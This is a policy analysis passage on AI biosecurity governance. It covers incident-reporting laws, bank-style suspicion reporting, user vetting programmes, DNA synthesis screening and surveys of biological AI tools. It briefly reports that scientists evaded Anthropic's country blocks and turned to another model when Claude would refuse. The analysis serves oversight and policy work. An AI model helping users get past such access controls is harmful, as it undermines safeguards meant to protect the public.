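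The evasion of Anthropic's controls is harder to interpret. Koblentz said that secrecy can indicate a weapons programme, but that these scientists may have wanted the best available tools for their careers. A second expert, whom Gounder does not name, thought the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers seeking the help their American and European colleagues can get. Because Anthropic blocks whole countries, any scientist in those countries has to evade its controls to use Claude, so evasion alone is poor evidence of a plan to do harm.

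Koblentz's caution seems justified, but it does not mean Anthropic was wrong to act. A company can reasonably refuse to help with research whose purpose it cannot determine, especially when the user has broken its terms. It would need much better evidence to tell a government that a particular scientist is working on a weapon.

Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the activity and making it public. He complained that both steps were voluntary and that no US policy requires developers to assess their models for serious biological risks.

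### Whether the company had to report the chikungunya case

California's law was the only one of the three state laws in force when Anthropic found the chikungunya case in May 2026. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the reported facts do not fit any of them:

- **Access to the model's weights.** The users reached a service that runs the model. Nobody is known to have obtained the weights, and nobody was injured.
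- **Harm from a catastrophic risk.** There was no known harm.
- **Loss of control.** The model did not escape its developer's control or cause an injury.
- **Deception by the model.** People deceived Anthropic about who they were, but the law covers only a model that deceives its developer.

Anthropic therefore had no duty under SB 53 to report the case, even though it considered the case serious enough to tell the authorities. A California State Senate press release on the bill gave "model-enabled CBRN threats" as an example of what companies would have to report. That description would fit the case better, but the enacted text requires harm, and a court would be unlikely to interpret it as covering a threat without harm.

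The result would be the same in New York and Illinois, even if the case had arisen after their laws take effect in January 2027. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists the same four events. Its 72-hour clock can start with a reasonable belief that an incident "has occurred", but not with a belief that the research might one day cause an outbreak. The Illinois General Assembly's Act has the same limitation.

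The state laws also do little to encourage voluntary reports of such cases. A company using the reporting channels is asked why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, which it could not answer for a foiled attempt. The exemptions from public-records laws cover reports of critical safety incidents, so a voluntary report of an event that doesn't qualify might not be confidential. A cautious lawyer could advise the company to say nothing in writing. California's first annual summary, due in 2027, could accurately list no biological incidents even though Anthropic alone described five worrying cases in the year it covers.

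European rules do not require a report either, because a serious incident under the AI Act also requires actual harm. Under the Code of Practice, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a suspicion can trigger a report, but only if the suspicion is that the model caused harm that has already happened. The chikungunya case might qualify as a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation in which a serious incident could have materialised but did not. However, signatories need to mention near misses only when they report a serious incident that may be connected.

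The Commission has not filled this gap. Its draft guidance on serious incidents (European Commission, 2025) covers high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes the duty for general-purpose models. It later published a reporting form for those models, which follows the Code's list of required information, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The form therefore helps a developer that has an incident to report, but does not widen the duty.

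Changing the facts of the case shows where the duties would begin. The second and third rows below are hypothetical.

| Facts | California, New York and Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|
| The case as Anthropic reported it | No report required | No report required |
| A laboratory accident makes three workers seriously ill, and Claude's help contributed | No report, because too few people were hurt and no weapon was involved | Report within 15 days, or 10 if one of them dies |
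| Someone deliberately releases the virus and seriously injures 60 people | Report, if Claude gave expert-level help that materially contributed | Report within 15 days, or 10 if anyone dies |

The third row would still be open to dispute in the states. Claude blocked the original proposal and later gave editorial help, so a developer could deny that editing amounts to expert-level assistance in creating a weapon. Investigators would also have to link the outbreak to the research and the research to the model, possibly long after the developer had deleted its ordinary logs.

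### How banks report suspicion

Banks already must report transactions that may turn out to be innocent. Under the US Bank Secrecy Act, a bank must file a suspicious activity report when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction above a certain amount, usually $5,000, involves a crime. It normally has 30 days from detecting the relevant facts, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. The report goes to the Treasury Department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, where investigators can search it alongside reports from other banks. The bank must not tell the customer about the report, and the law protects it from being sued for filing.

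This system has some features that AI law lacks: nobody has to be harmed before the bank reports, and the reports go to a specialist agency that receives information from several institutions. A scientist who asked three AI companies for help with different parts of the same project would look less suspicious to each company than to an agency that heard from all three.

The system also produces a large number of reports, with US financial institutions filing about 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year. A survey published in 2018 by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, covered 19 banks that had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed some 640,000 reports. At the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. The group wants lighter rules, and a report can be useful without a follow-up call to the bank, so 4% probably understates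 the reports' value. But banks do have an incentive to report too much, because a regulator can fine them for missing a suspicious customer and will rarely punish them for reporting an innocent one.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Fraud and money laundering are common, whereas attempts to make biological weapons are extremely rare. Banks must also verify their customers' identities, while an AI company may have only an email address and a payment card, either of which may be false.

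The EU's Digital Services Act is a closer parallel. It requires companies that host users' content to inform the authorities promptly if they become aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, including one that is likely to happen in future. It is unsettled when an AI chatbot counts as a hosting service. Even if it does, the duty applies only when the company suspects a crime, and a state-funded project on an endemic virus may be legal where it takes place.

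The US Constitution limits how far such a duty could go. If the government forced companies to search everyone's conversations for evidence of crime, courts might treat the companies as government agents and require warrants. The federal law on child sexual abuse material avoids this problem by requiring providers to report what they find but not to look for it. A biology law could do the same, but a developer that chose not to monitor its users would then have almost nothing to report.

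### How small error rates produce mostly false reports

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a million people a year ask a model about advanced biology, and 20 of them want to make a weapon. The developer's monitoring software flags 18 of those 20 people and 0.5% of everyone else. Trained biologists then read the flagged conversations and judge 15 of the 18 genuine cases suspicious, along with 2% of the innocent ones.

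| Stage | Genuine cases | Innocent people | Share that is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users asking about advanced biology | 20 | 999,980 | 0.002% |
| Flagged by the software | 18 | 5,000 | 0.36% |
| Kept after human review | 15 | 100 | 13% |

If the law required the company to report every flag, an agency would receive about 279 reports for each genuine case, because genuine cases are so rare. The agency would soon ignore most of the reports and could miss the 18 genuine cases.

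Human review cuts the number of reports from 5,018 to 115, of which about one in eight is genuine. An agency could realistically look into all of them. However, the reviewers miss three genuine cases, in addition to the two that the software missed. If each review took two hours, the company would need about 10,000 hours of work a year, or roughly six full-time biologists. A large developer could easily afford this, but a small one might not be able to.

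The result depends heavily on the number of genuine cases, which nobody knows. If there were two instead of 20, the same process would still accuse about 100 innocent people but find only one or two genuine cases.

The assumption about reviewers may also be too optimistic. Anthropic's investigators studied the five published cases closely and still could not determine what the scientists intended. Reviewers with the same uncertainty would either keep many more innocent people on the list or discard many more genuine cases. Koblentz's criteria suggest that some of the evidence reviewers need is outside the conversation, in publications and funding records, which a government could often access more easily than the company.

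Two kinds of report therefore make sense. The company would name a user only if a qualified person had reviewed the case and found specific grounds to suspect that the user intended harm. It would report other worrying cases, probably including most of Anthropic's five, to the government without names, describing the research, the safeguards involved and the outcome. Aviation has a similar arrangement, in which NASA collects confidential reports of near misses from pilots and others, removes their identities and publishes the lessons.

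Who receives the report would matter as much as the threshold for reporting. A state emergency office could do little with a report about a foreign virologist, and the police usually have no power over research in another country. A federal office with bioweapons experts and access to intelligence could at least compare the report with what the government already knew.

### The Canadian debate on when to call the police

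This question became urgent in Canada after an 18-year-old killed eight people in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. *The Wall Street Journal* then reported that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content. Staff had debated whether to tell the police, but the company decided that the account did not meet its threshold for doing so, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

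Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's representatives and said they might legislate. The company promised to loosen its criteria for reporting accounts and to set up a direct contact with the Canadian police. It said it would have reported the attacker's account under the new criteria, and disclosed that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban.

The case did not involve biology, but OpenAI's original threshold would have worked even less well for biological risks, because they may be credible months before they are imminent. By the time an attack was days away, the person might have stopped using the model. A threshold based on the seriousness of the possible harm and the strength of the evidence would be better than one based on timing.

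The Tumbler Ridge case supports only limited conclusions, however. OpenAI had to decide without knowing which of the people who wrote about violence would act, so the right decision looks more obvious in hindsight than it was at the time. The public does not know how many similar accounts OpenAI had banned whose owners never hurt anyone. A law written in response to one missed case could easily require reports on all such accounts.

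The problem would be worse in biology. A police officer can visit someone who has written about shooting people, ask about weapons and speak to relatives, but few local officers could tell whether a conversation about a virus was part of a doctoral thesis or plans for an attack. A reporting duty like those debated in Canada would need a specialist to assess the report before the police approached anyone, except in an emergency.

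### Sharing information between companies and with governments

The chikungunya case shows why a report to the government is not always enough. The operator turned to another company's model when Claude was likely to refuse. Gounder notes that Anthropic did not name that model or say whether it answered. If the other company knew nothing of Anthropic's investigation, it would see only a biologist asking a technical question.

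Anthropic says it shared its findings in this case with the affected companies and with government authorities. It does not say whether it did so in the other four biological cases, though it says in general that it shares intelligence where appropriate. Leading developers in the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement is voluntary and does not bind companies outside the group, whose models a refused user may try next.

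Several laws make companies cautious about sharing more. The US Stored Communications Act restricts what companies that carry or store the public's communications may voluntarily give the government. It has an exception for emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury, but a research project that might become dangerous in a year would probably not qualify. Courts have not settled how far the Act applies to conversations with an AI model. Companies may argue that users consented to disclosure by accepting the terms of service, although few users will have read them.

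Under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, a company can have a legitimate interest in telling the authorities about a possible crime. A list of suspects shared among companies would be much harder to justify. Rivals that agree to refuse the same customers could also be accused of an illegal boycott under competition law. Partly for these reasons, Anthropic asks for legal protection in its proposed federal framework. In 2015 Congress gave companies such protection for sharing technical signs of hacking, but a series of questions about a biological virus would not fit that law's definitions.

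Companies could share much of the useful information without naming anyone or revealing a conversation. They could describe the kind of project, the safeguard that stopped it and the technical traces of the accounts involved. Anthropic's report already publishes such traces for several hacking and fraud cases so that other companies can look for them, but not for the biological cases, where publishing them could have exposed the scientists. Sharing the information privately between safety teams would be less risky, as long as the recipients used it only to start their own review and did not ban people automatically.

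Governments also need to share information with companies. Anthropic argues that developers see activity that even governments do not, which is plausible, since one researcher disclosed details of a national programme while writing progress reports. But a government may know that a harmless-looking institute has links to a weapons programme, or that a suspicious-looking one makes vaccines. If it could tell developers this, they would ban fewer innocent people and miss fewer dangerous ones. Intelligence agencies are often reluctant to share such knowledge because doing so could reveal their sources.

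### The risk to innocent scientists

Being wrongly suspected of working on biological weapons can ruin a career. In 2002 the US attorney general publicly called Steven Hatfill, a scientist who had worked in biodefence, a "person of interest" in the investigation of the previous year's anthrax letters. Hatfill lost his job and spent years under suspicion. In 2008 the government settled his lawsuit for about $5.8 million and then formally cleared him. Hatfill knew he was a suspect and could sue, but a scientist named in a confidential report from an AI company might never learn why a visa application or a grant had failed.

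The burden would also fall unevenly. Virologists and toxicologists ask the questions that monitoring systems look for, so most false reports would be about them. Scientists from countries the US government regards as adversaries would be at particular risk, because Anthropic treated institutional links to such states as a reason for concern. Those links can be relevant, but most of the 35 research efforts in its search were ordinary science. The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, in 2022 after critics said it had cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese origin.

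Fear of being reported could also drive legitimate scientists to unmonitored open-weight models, as overly strict filters can. A determined attacker, meanwhile, would have good reason to avoid the developer's service from the start.

Bank secrecy rules are a poor guide because they protect the bank that reports and offer little to the customer. A law on biological suspicion could still shield a company that reports in good faith after a proper review, but it should not shield one that forwards whatever its software flags. The law could require the agency to delete a report within a fixed period unless it found supporting evidence, and to forbid other officials from refusing a visa or a grant because of the report alone. Secrecy is sometimes necessary during an investigation. Once the investigation has ended without result, the scientist should normally be told and have a way to correct the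 record with every company and agency that received the accusation.

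## Vetting users and controlling access

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reserve some of their strongest help with biology for people and institutions they have approved, so that they already know who the user is if they find a worrying conversation. Neither US nor European AI law requires this vetting, so the rules are in application forms and contracts.

### What OpenAI demands

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets the terms on which organisations can use the company's mainline models for biology. Applicants must prove their identity, their affiliation with the organisation and their authority to apply on its behalf. The research must fit the institution's mission, so a cancer institute would need to explain why it wanted help with crop viruses. OpenAI can ask for further documents before it approves an application and at any time afterwards.

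An approved customer may use the programme only for the research described in its application. The permitted categories are broad and include developing drugs, vaccines and diagnostics, public-health work, computational biology, support for laboratory research, supervised teaching and "life-sciences diligence", which presumably means examining a biotechnology company before investing in it. Most of the restriction therefore comes from the customer's own description of its project, so a vague description leaves more freedom unless OpenAI asks for detail.

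The terms also address risks inside the customer's organisation. The customer confirms that it has misconduct policies, channels for reporting colleagues, and basic controls such as regular access reviews, separation of duties for privileged roles and background checks "where appropriate". It must name someone to watch for insider threats and oversee use of the programme. These controls are needed because an identity check happens only once, and a trusted employee may turn dangerous or lend out an account years later.

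The terms give OpenAI most of the power. It can suspend or end access "in its sole discretion", without a refund, and can change the terms by posting a new version. If someone uses the customer's credentials in breach of the terms and a third party makes a claim against OpenAI, the customer has to cover the cost, unless it is a government body that cannot legally agree to do so. A large drug company can insure against such a claim, but a small laboratory might reasonably decide not to apply for access.

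OpenAI sets stricter conditions for GPT-Rosalind, a life-science research model it introduced in April 2026. Through its *Request access* form, it offers the model as a research preview to institutions whose work has a clear public benefit. The institution must make one person accountable for safety, admit only individuals with an approved need, give them no more access than their work requires and withdraw it promptly. The person who submits the form also goes through a government ID check. The form mentions no such check for the scientists who will use the model, so OpenAI appears to rely on the institution to vet them.

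OpenAI also runs the *Life Science Research Special Access Program* for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. The models available through it answer dual-use questions in more detail but still refuse to help with weapons. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, the company announced sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind for groups building defensive tools, such as Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which develops screening for DNA orders. Qualified applicants from any country may apply, including academic and nonprofit teams.

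The approved uses in OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) exclude dangerous gain-of-function research, as defined in a 2025 US executive order on biological research "or any successor U.S. government framework". The US government can therefore change what OpenAI's biodefence partners may do by revising its definition, without passing a law on AI.

### Anthropic's and Google's programmes

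Life scientists who want to use Mythos 5.2 apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled its first participants by the start of September, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. At that point, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic was working with the government on giving access to others in the US and abroad. The programme relaxes only the safeguards that hinder professional research and development.

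Anthropic's announcements give much less detail than OpenAI's forms about what an applicant has to show. In its public sign-up form, *Claude Mythos access*, Anthropic promises to contact people whose organisation may be eligible but lists no criteria. One known condition is the default 30-day data retention. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, eligible customers in the company's separate cybersecurity programme can keep an existing zero-retention arrangement until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is available to them. Anthropic mentions no such exception for life scientists.

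Google's nearest equivalent looks more like a set of partnerships than an application scheme. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) describes giving "trusted researchers" access to its latest AI systems to speed up the design of vaccines and other countermeasures. The announcement does not define "trusted". It invites new partners and reports more than 15 partnerships with governments, biosecurity organisations and research groups in the previous year. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) also reported wider access for these groups. Google DeepMind also has a programme for US national laboratories, and Brookhaven National Laboratory lists AlphaGenome, a model that helps interpret DNA, among the tools it planned to add in early 2026.

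### The customer's 24-hour duty to report

Under the Trusted Access terms, a customer must tell OpenAI within 24 hours about any suspected or actual unauthorised access, any misuse of the programme and any breach of the terms. No AI statute imposes a reporting duty on OpenAI that is both as fast and as broad.

| | Customer, under OpenAI's terms | Developer, under the state laws | Developer, under the EU Code |
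|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Suspected or actual unauthorised access, misuse or breach of terms | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
| Must biological misuse have hurt anyone? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Usual deadline | 24 hours | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois from 2027 | 10 days for a death, 15 for serious harm to health |
| Recipient | OpenAI | State officials | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
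| Main sanction | Loss of access | Civil penalty | Fine |

If a student at an approved university borrows a supervisor's account to ask about a toxin, the university has to tell OpenAI by the next day, even if the question was for coursework. But OpenAI would have no duty under these laws to report a plan to poison a city if its staff stopped the plan in time.

Part of the difference is reasonable. A customer's report to its supplier takes little effort, and a mistaken one usually leads only to some awkward correspondence, whereas a mistaken report to the government can put an innocent scientist under investigation. But the contract shows that OpenAI considers it practical for an organisation to report suspicions within a day, without waiting for harm, so it would be hard for the company to argue that it could not do something similar within a week.

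The contract also has weaknesses as a reporting system. The information goes to OpenAI, a private company, and nothing in the Trusted Access terms commits OpenAI to pass it on. A customer that reports its own mistake may lose access, so it has a reason not to report it, and OpenAI may have no other way of finding out.

### What the companies have not disclosed

None of the three companies discloses in its programme documents how many applicants it has rejected, how often it audits approved customers or how much misuse it has found among them. Without these figures, outsiders can judge the rules but not how well they work. The rejection rate alone would be hard to interpret, because a company that turned away 2% of applicants might have lax reviewers or an application form that discourages unsuitable people from applying.

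Audits would be more informative. A regulator could submit realistic but fictitious applications, some with forged affiliations and some from unusual but genuine laboratories, and count the wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections. It could also visit a sample of customers to check whether the named safety lead exists and has reviewed the list of users. The US government plans tests of this kind for companies that sell synthetic DNA.

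### The Select Agent Program

Rules on access to dangerous biology are much older for physical materials than for AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States has no overarching federal biosafety and biosecurity law with enforceable penalties beyond those of the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers only certain agents and toxins.

Congress began to regulate transfers of dangerous pathogens and toxins in 1996 and extended the rules to possession after the anthrax letters of 2001. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Department of Agriculture keep the list of regulated agents, which includes the organisms that cause anthrax and Ebola. A laboratory must register before holding a listed agent, and the FBI checks each person who will have access. The law bars some people, such as those with serious criminal convictions. The laboratory must also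 appoint a responsible official, submit to inspections, get approval for transfers and report any theft, loss or release immediately. Anyone refused access can appeal in writing. The federal programme publishes yearly totals of inspections and reported incidents, but no AI company publishes similar totals for its approved users.

Even careful vetting can miss a dangerous insider. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters were sent by Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who died before he could stand trial. The government later added ongoing assessments of staff who work with the most dangerous agents. This history supports OpenAI's decision to ask for insider controls as well as credentials.

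Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University estimated in 2010 that the programme's laws had made work on anthrax and Ebola two to five times as expensive, measured in papers per dollar of funding. Some of that increase may have had other causes, such as an influx of new money and new laboratories. Even so, research could become more expensive if legislators applied the same procedure to every biologist who wants to use an AI model.

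### The 2026 policy on DNA synthesis

Laboratories often order DNA from companies that manufacture it to a given sequence. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace the screening of these orders back to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Manufacturers screened voluntarily for most of the time since then. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a binding policy, which works as follows:

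1. NIST sets standards for screening and verifies the "screeners" that check orders.
2. HHS, working with the Department of Agriculture, publishes a list of approved suppliers.
3. Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA or RNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from suppliers on that list.
4. The suppliers send orders of 50 or more nucleotides to a verified screener, check who their customers are, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years.

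CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the 2024 framework relied mainly on suppliers to certify themselves. The new policy also penalizes violators. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that they can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and that one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

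The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories and individuals, so suppliers that serve only them have little reason to pay for screening. NTI wants Congress to combine two pending bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law covering every supplier. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, says that Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will have enough money. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rules cover new synthesis machines but not the many already in use.

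The policy puts no clear duty on AI developers. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI have all asked Congress to make DNA screening mandatory. Their request is sensible, but unlike a similar rule for AI, it would put duties on another industry rather than on their own companies.

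### Which of these features suit software

| Feature | In physical biology | For an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A listed agent, or an order for DNA | Hard to copy, because nobody can list dangerous questions in the same way |
| Identity checks | Individuals with access, or customers placing orders | Easy to copy for an institution, harder for each person behind a shared account |
| Accountable official | Each registered laboratory has one | Easy to copy; OpenAI already asks for one |
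| Control of each use | A benchtop machine must refuse jobs that no verified screener has authorised | Easy to copy; a filter does much the same |
| Recovery | Officials can seize or destroy material | Impossible for an answer already given, though a company can end access at once |
| Records | At least eight years for DNA orders | Suitable for the vetting file, too intrusive for every conversation |

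The scale also differs, since the Select Agent Program oversees a few hundred laboratories and far more scientists use chatbots for biology. FBI checks on all these scientists would take years, and most of the people checked would be asking about routine experiments.

It is also harder to control how people share a model's answers than how they share DNA. ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness, publicises guidance that recommends verifying each recipient of DNA with a sequence of concern and recording every transfer. This is feasible for physical samples, but a scientist can paste a model's answer into an email to twenty colleagues, and recording every such transfer would be impractical.

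A DNA manufacturer sees only the order, whereas an AI company can follow a project over months if it keeps logs, and can stop helping as soon as the work departs from the approved purpose. Legislators could therefore accept a lighter initial check than the one for anthrax, provided that monitoring continues.

### What a legal duty to verify customers could specify

A law would first have to define the help that requires verification. The simplest definition, whatever biological help a developer withholds from the general public, would let a company escape the duty by withholding less, so a regulator would need to set a minimum. The 2024 framework for DNA suggests a way to keep the burden proportionate. Under it, suppliers checked every customer's identity but examined legitimacy only when an order contained a sequence of concern (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). An AI developer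 could likewise ask all professional biologists to prove their identity, but ask about their projects only when they request the most sensitive help.

Legitimacy should probably depend on the person, the purpose and the oversight together. Backing from an institution that knows the scientist, has approved the project and will answer for misuse is better evidence than a doctorate alone. The law could accept a university, company, hospital or public-health agency in this role if it had a named official and a way to review risky work.

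Someone then has to certify that these conditions hold. Developers now do this themselves, so a scientist who wants to compare several models has to apply to each company and may get different answers. The government could decide instead, as it does for select agents, or it could accredit independent bodies and test them, as NIST will do with DNA screeners. A certificate that every developer accepted would avoid repeated reviews. If 10,000 laboratories applied and each review took four hours, a single system would need about 40,000 hours of work, or roughly two dozen full-time staff. If each laboratory applied separately to four developers, the reviews would take four times as many hours.

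A certificate shared across developers would be a more attractive target for theft, and a wrong refusal would shut a scientist out everywhere. Developers should still be able to suspend a certified user on specific evidence, and applicants need a proper appeal. The certifying body could decide within 30 days, give its reasons in writing, and send disputed cases to a panel that includes working biologists and is independent of developers. It would need a faster process for public-health teams during an outbreak.

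Clear criteria help honest applicants but may also help dishonest ones. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, includes among its goals for DNA screening cheap and easy access for legitimate customers and "strategic ambiguity", so that a bad actor cannot easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. Both goals are possible for AI access if the law states publicly what applicants must prove and lets reviewers keep secret how they check it.

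Small laboratories would struggle with rules written for large ones. A three-person company cannot meaningfully separate duties, and an independent researcher has no misconduct office. A university or nonprofit body could sponsor such applicants, review their projects and hold the vetting file. The sponsor would need some protection from liability, because few institutions would sponsor an outsider if they had to give an indemnity like the one in OpenAI's terms. Alternatively, applicants could accept closer monitoring in place of internal controls.

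Foreign laboratories are harder to vet because an American certifying body cannot easily check a small institute in another country, and intelligence about it may be secret. The law could recognise certificates from countries with comparable systems and require individual assessment of other applicants. Nationality is a poor substitute for such an assessment, although the Select Agent Program bars most nationals of countries that the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that DNA suppliers worldwide may adopt American screening for access to the US market. That incentive would be weaker for vetting AI users, because a foreign laboratory that fails an American check can choose a different model.

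### Whether to restrict the strongest help at all

The case for restricting access is that few people need the most sensitive help. Most questions about biology come from students, patients and scientists doing ordinary work, and a less capable model can answer nearly all of them. If only a few thousand laboratories need more, vetting them is a small burden compared with the harm from one engineered epidemic, and it lets them avoid the strictest filters. OpenAI adds that defenders should have strong tools before less responsible actors get similar ones, but the benefit depends on how long that lead lasts.

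Vetting is less effective against trained experts. Some of the scientists in Anthropic's five published cases might have passed a check of their credentials alone. Checking the institution, its funders and the project's purpose would probably have stopped more of them, but it could not catch a scientist at a respected university who hid a private plan.

Access is already unequal. In August, Anthropic offered scientists around the world 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions but limited researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus models. A physicist could therefore use a stronger model than a biologist could. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026) requires the applicant to lead research at an accredited university or nonprofit institution. The plan offers only a discount, not access to restricted biological capabilities, but it shows which scientists a company finds easiest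 to verify. OpenAI's special access programme likewise starts with existing customers.

The companies have tried to soften this. Anthropic said that projects in its grant programme for rare-disease research might be eligible for exemptions from the biology filter, which could help small charities and start-ups. But exemptions are at the company's discretion, so a laboratory cannot plan three years of research around one.

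Private companies may also be poor judges of science. Their reviewers have to decide whether a project is legitimate and fits an institution's mission. Funding agencies and biosafety committees normally make these decisions, with specialist advice and some accountability. The companies may also compete with the applicants. Google DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs designs drugs, and Anthropic has its own protein designers. There is no evidence that Google DeepMind or Anthropic has turned away a rival, but outsiders could not tell without published refusals or an outside appeal process.

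Restriction could concentrate power further as the models improve. If a restricted model speeds up drug design as much as Anthropic believes, the company that controls access will influence which firms succeed and which diseases get attention. Governments gain influence too, because Anthropic and US officials jointly decide on foreign access to Mythos, and no statute limits the reasons they can use. Moving certification to a public body would reduce the companies' power, but it could increase the government's, and industry would still have some influence over it. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage, as a risk for DNA screening.

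These objections are much stronger against secret and unappealable decisions than against vetting itself. A law could answer most of them by keeping the restriction narrow, requiring reasons for refusals, and barring developers from rejecting applicants for being competitors. Some inequality would remain, because the forms would still be easier for an institution with a compliance office than for a scientist working alone.

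## Biological tools and open-weight models beyond these duties

Filters, logs and user checks all depend on a company that receives each prompt. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer usually doesn't know that the user exists, so it can't vet or ban that person or report their activity. Users can also retrain the model, which may weaken its refusals.

These features have ordinary commercial uses. When Amazon (2026) released the open-weight model Ergo on 1 December, it said that customers wanted to run models on their own hardware and customise them with their own data. A hospital that runs a model on its own hardware does not need to negotiate a zero-retention contract.

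The laws do not exempt a model just because its weights are open. A company above both of the states' thresholds must publish a framework and test results whether it sells access or gives the weights away. The AI Act exempts open-source developers from some duties, but not from those for models with systemic risk. The duty to report incidents also continues after the weights are released, though the developer would probably learn of an incident from the news.

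Some users of open-weight models still have a provider. Ergo, for example, has about 1.1 trillion parameters, far too many for a personal computer, so many people will rent access from a hosting company. That company can see their prompts, but it has no duties under the state laws unless it also trains frontier models.

Most biological AI tools are much smaller. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey by the AI research group Epoch AI, finds that they typically have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. Where developers reported training compute, it ranged from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ operations. The states' threshold of 10²⁶ is a hundred times the top of that range, and a university laboratory would also fall below the threshold of $500 million in AI revenue. Only the revoked federal threshold for biological-sequence models, 10²³, was low enough to cover the largest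 of these tools.

A lower compute threshold might still cover the wrong tools. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* argued in 2024 that compute predicts the abilities of chatbots well, but that nobody knew whether it also predicts those of biological tools. Epoch AI thinks progress in these tools depends more on the quantity and quality of data than on compute.

### What the surveys of biological tools found

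The most detailed survey is the *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools*, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published in September 2025. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) reports that the researchers found 890 tools in the scientific literature, 196 through expert suggestions and 45 through targeted searches. Of these 1,131 tools, 367 seemed to have frontier capabilities. The researchers then picked 57 that covered eight kinds of work, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, and that varied in technical design and in capabilities relevant to misuse.

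RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* scored 57 tools on their capabilities, maturity and availability, then combined the scores. It rated 13 tools Red, meaning high concern, and 15 Amber, meaning they should get case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action.

People often quote these results together with a figure on safeguards from a different study. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a summary of the International AI Safety Report, gives all three.

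| Figure | Original study | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 23% of tools have high misuse potential | Global Risk Index | 13 of the 57 selected tools |
| 61.5% of those are fully open source | Global Risk Index | 8 of the 13 |
| 3% of 375 tools have any safeguard | Apparently Epoch AI's 2025 dataset | Fewer than 3% of a separate collection of more than 360 models |

The 23% probably overstates the share of all biological AI tools that deserve a Red rating, because the researchers deliberately chose advanced and varied ones. If none of the tools they left out deserved that rating, the share would be about 1% of the 1,131, and the true share is probably between 1% and 23%. The 61.5% is based on so few tools that reclassifying one would move it by almost eight percentage points.

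A Red rating is also a reason to test a tool, since the rating itself is not based on testing. Zakaria recommends urgent evaluations and red-teaming of the priority tools, and better threat modelling in future assessments. Outsiders cannot easily check the ratings because the Index does not name the 57 tools, as Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*. Withholding the names is sensible, since a public ranking would help people choose which tools to misuse.

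The Index is also becoming outdated. Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research, and RAND describes existing assessments as mostly static. RAND is building an observatory that will track new tools continuously, with summaries for the public and details for trusted governments.

The safeguards figure comes from *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, in which Villalobos and Atanasov focused on recent models that were especially capable, large or influential. They found that the most capable models tended to have more safeguards, so the average understates protection in the models where it matters most.

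Epoch AI's later survey is much larger. Its researchers collected about 34,000 papers, used language models to filter them and extract details, and identified 1,196 models released since September 2024. They annotated 72 notable models by hand. Only 3.2% of the 1,196 had any documented safeguard, and 2.5% had a documented risk assessment. More than half of the models with safeguards were frontier language models. Among all other models, 1.4% (about 17) had a documented safeguard.

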